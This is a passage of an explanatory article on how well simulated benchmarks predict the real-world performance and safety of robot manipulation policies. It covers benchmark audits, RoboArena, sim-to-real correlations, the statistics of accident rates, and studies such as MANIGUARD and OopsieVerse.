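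A high score may not measure the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Hickok describes an audit of five benchmark suites, *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026), which replaced LIBERO's written instructions with a code for each task. The resulting policy nearly matched the best published results without processing any language. The audit also found claimed improvements that could have been due to chance, and signs that researchers were gradually overfitting to the tests. These findings give good reasons to doubt that the scores predict real performance, though the audit didn't measure how well they do.

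### Sharing the cost of real tests

Laboratories can also pool their real robots. RoboArena, which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues presented in 2025, is a network of test stations where evaluators compare two policies without knowing which is which. This reduces bias, and testing on real robots avoids simulator errors. Both policies run under the same conditions, so a difficult scene affects both.

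Sedlacek and colleagues note that RoboArena doesn't vary one factor at a time, so a team can't tell whether lighting or camera position caused a failure. The setups also change frequently, which makes results hard to reproduce. A simulator can move only the lamp and keep the rest of the scene identical.

Simulated scores have agreed well with RoboArena's so far. The correlation was 0.98 for PolaRiS and 0.96 for picking up objects in *MolmoSpaces* (2026), another simulated benchmark, where the result was based on 752 real tests. The MolmoSpaces correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because they were based on fewer real tests.

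Jain and colleagues warn that their simulator covers only a small part of what RoboArena tests and leaves out things such as soft objects and complicated contact. The high correlation suggests that models that handle rigid objects well have also tended to do well on the rest. A new model that was unusually good with cloth could break this pattern, and its advantage would not show up in the simulator. PolaRiS, REALM and RoboArena all use the same type of robot arm and camera setup, so their agreement may not extend to a humanoid.

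### Doyle's catch

The safety researcher David Woods calls a general problem with such tests "Doyle's catch", after the control engineer John Doyle. Simulation and prototyping tools have become so good that people can demonstrate almost anything under ideal enough conditions. Real conditions are far from ideal, so a system that works in a demonstration may still need much more development before it can cope with them.

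Robot benchmarks contain many idealisations of this kind. Hickok uses only rigid objects and solvable arrangements, and stops the clock while the language model is running. The real-world test can be idealised too. Kadian and colleagues used tall cardboard boxes as obstacles because the robot's camera and laser scanner could both detect them easily, whereas a table has only thin legs at the scanner's height. Their correlation therefore applies to tidy rooms, both simulated and real, and could be much lower in a room full of chairs.

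Simulated tests are still useful, since a policy that fails under ideal conditions will usually fail under harder ones. One exception is Yin and colleagues' peg-inserting policy, which did 30 points better on the real arm than in simulation. A team that had discarded it after the simulated test would have lost a good policy.

### Evidence about safety

Accidents should be rare, so measuring their rate takes many attempts. If a robot completes $N$ attempts without an accident, its true accident rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/N$. To show that the robot causes fewer than one accident in 10,000 attempts, a team would need about 30,000 real attempts without an accident. At 48 seconds each, that is 400 hours of operation. A simulator can run this many attempts quickly, but it misses accidents that it can't represent. For example, it can't record a broken mug if it models the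 mug as a rigid object.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, warn that a policy can still succeed in the real world while relying on a safety assumption that no longer holds. Suppose a mobile robot moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², and starts braking when a person is 30 cm away. In a simulator without delays, it stops after 25 cm. If the real camera and computer take a tenth of a second to react, the robot travels 10 cm before it brakes, so it needs 35 cm to stop and hits the person. The delay may not change how many mugs the robot delivers, so its success rate would not reveal the danger.

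Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence of safety. Even a formal guarantee depends on its assumptions. In the braking example, someone could prove that the robot always stops in time, and the proof would be correct for the simulator.

*MANIGUARD* (2026) measured how well simulated safety scores predict real ones. It tested three policies on a robot arm under matched conditions, with 30 simulated and 30 real attempts for each of 12 combinations of policy and condition. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations.

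*MANIGUARD* concludes that simulation predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is. Even the first claim seems too strong. Simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.88 for attempts that were both successful and safe, but this measure depends heavily on success, which the simulator predicted well. For violations alone, only two of the six clear rankings in simulation held on the real arm. The kinds of accident did carry over. For example, one policy knocked over an object before opening a drawer in both settings. Simulation therefore looks useful for discovering hazards, but not for estimating how often they occur.

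Simulation can also help prevent unsafe behavior. *OopsieVerse* (2026) uses a simulator that keeps track of damage to objects. A policy trained with this information and one trained without it each made 20 attempts on a real arm, half of them shelving a cereal box and half pouring water. The damage-aware policy completed the task in 75% of attempts and the other in 70%, but the damage-aware policy behaved unsafely in 15% of attempts, compared with 75% for the other. This difference in safety is much too large to be due to chance. But both policies received the positions of objects instead of camera images, and people judged the damage by eye.
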